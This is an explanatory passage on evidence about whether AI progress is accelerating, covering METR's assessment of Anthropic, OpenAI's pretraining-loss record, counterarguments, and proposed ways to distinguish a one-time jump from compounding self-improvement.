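Mythos's size may also explain part of the speed-up. It costs about five times as much to use as Anthropic's previous models, which suggests it is about five times as large. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that the scores fit a sudden jump when Mythos arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate. If the larger size caused the jump, AI's help with development would explain less of the speed-up, but a jump without faster progress afterwards doesn't fit the data.

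AI help is probably a substantial cause of Anthropic's current pace. METR saw much more evidence than its critics did, and the speedups staff reported are substantial even if we assume they are overestimates. The 80% figure is much less certain than the finding that progress sped up.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

Later in November, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI tests each model on the same sample of the company's own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The model reads the code one token at a time and assigns a probability, $p_i$, to the token that actually comes next. Its loss over $N$ tokens is

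$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i.$$

A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero.

Cotra and Denain, with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or 7.1 times as fast. At the old rate, the probability a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year on average; at the new rate, it would rise by about 17%. On the fitted lines, the loss fell more in the first six months after the change than in the three years before it.

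This is a bigger change than anything METR found at Anthropic, but it came after an unusually slow period. The forum commenter gw thinks OpenAI was releasing a backlog of research. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from about March 2026, code-named Spud, as the result of two years of research, gw notes. By gw's estimate, OpenAI then had five to six months before the training behind GPT-6.2 Astra, enough time for another very large run. If a backlog is the main cause, the loss should soon start to fall more slowly.

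The choice of test also matters, because training on more or better code would lower the loss on OpenAI's code without improving the model as much at other tasks.

Combined indexes of capability don't show a sevenfold change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a possible explanation that METR published on December 5. METR suggests that models differ in how much they gain from producing more tokens before they answer, so two models with the same loss can get quite different scores. METR calls this a hypothesis and reviewed the note less than its usual research.

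Pachocki published the record because he wants companies to use loss to control the pace of AI. Each would agree not to pass certain limits until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan responded with Anthropic's record, but warned that pretraining loss leaves out gains from reinforcement learning.

### Evidence that progress has not run away

In September 2026 Naam argued that nothing in the data looked like runaway acceleration. He wrote before METR's assessment and OpenAI's loss record came out, so he had to rely mostly on public models. Mowshowitz, who thinks progress is accelerating dangerously, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and no other change of pace. METR's time horizons, which include models from many companies, also show no clear acceleration since 2024.

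METR's assessment is good evidence that Anthropic sped up, but a company can double its pace without starting a runaway acceleration. Naam's conclusion still fits every measurement so far except perhaps OpenAI's loss record, which covers less than a year of faster progress.

Another approach is to count what people and AI systems discover. In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had raised the rate. Such records don't depend on staff surveys or on tests that models can max out. But a simple count treats a minor software flaw like a major one, and discoveries can take months to become public. The records also omit the training methods that AI companies keep secret, which matter most for self-improvement. The study also predates the major proofs that AI produced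 that autumn.

### Telling a one-time speed-up from a compounding one

A doubled pace shows that the first parts of the loop work. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now thinks that better AI adds much more research labour than he had expected, and that full automation is therefore closer. He is less sure that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. The speed-up counts against the view that a shortage of chips for experiments would cancel out almost all the benefit of extra researchers. But a shortage could still matter later. Anthropic's chip supply grew throughout, so nobody has seen what happens when it stays fixed.

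A loop too weak to sustain itself could also produce the same doubling. By the calculation in the previous section, a loop at about half the necessary strength would roughly double the pace of progress and leave it there. Cotra points out that if the acceleration instead compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A year of data can't tell these possibilities apart, as these invented gains on a capability index show:

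| What happened | First half-year | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A single jump, then the old pace | 22 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| A lasting doubling of the pace | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A compounding loop | 12 | 18 | 27 | 40 |

The last three all gain 30 points in the first year, about what Anthropic gained. Their half-year figures differ, but could be hard to tell apart in practice because companies release models irregularly and each score is uncertain. By the end of the second year, the totals would be 46, 60 and 97, which would be easy to tell apart.

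Todd wrote in the spring that the next one or two large releases would show whether Mythos was a fluke. Anthropic's later models stayed above the old trend, so a single jump is now the least likely of these explanations. It is still unclear whether the pace will rise again.

The other companies provide a second test. If AI agents caused the speed-up, companies with equally good agents should speed up too, once they learn to use them. If reasoning training caused it, Anthropic's progress should continue in a straight line at the new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024.

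Progress can also accelerate because companies buy chips or hire people faster, so a rising pace would be much stronger evidence of a compounding loop if chips and staff grew no faster than before. Todd also watches the price of renting chips, which normally falls by about 30% a year but rose by about 30% in the four months before he wrote. Prices would keep rising if better software raised each chip's value faster than manufacturers could build new ones, although ordinary demand for AI can also raise them.

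A company could measure how much AI speeds up its researchers by limiting some randomly chosen projects to last year's model for a month and seeing how much less they got done than the others. Repeating this with each new model would show whether the help from AI was still growing. If Cotra is right that better methods get harder to find, that help has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace, so a plateau would be an early sign of a slowdown.

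Measuring any of this requires tests that the newest models can't max out. Anthropic said in August that it had become less confident in its assessment because its most concrete tests were losing their ability to measure further improvement. Scores near the maximum have little room to rise, so progress on these tests would appear to slow even if AI were improving itself at a compounding rate.
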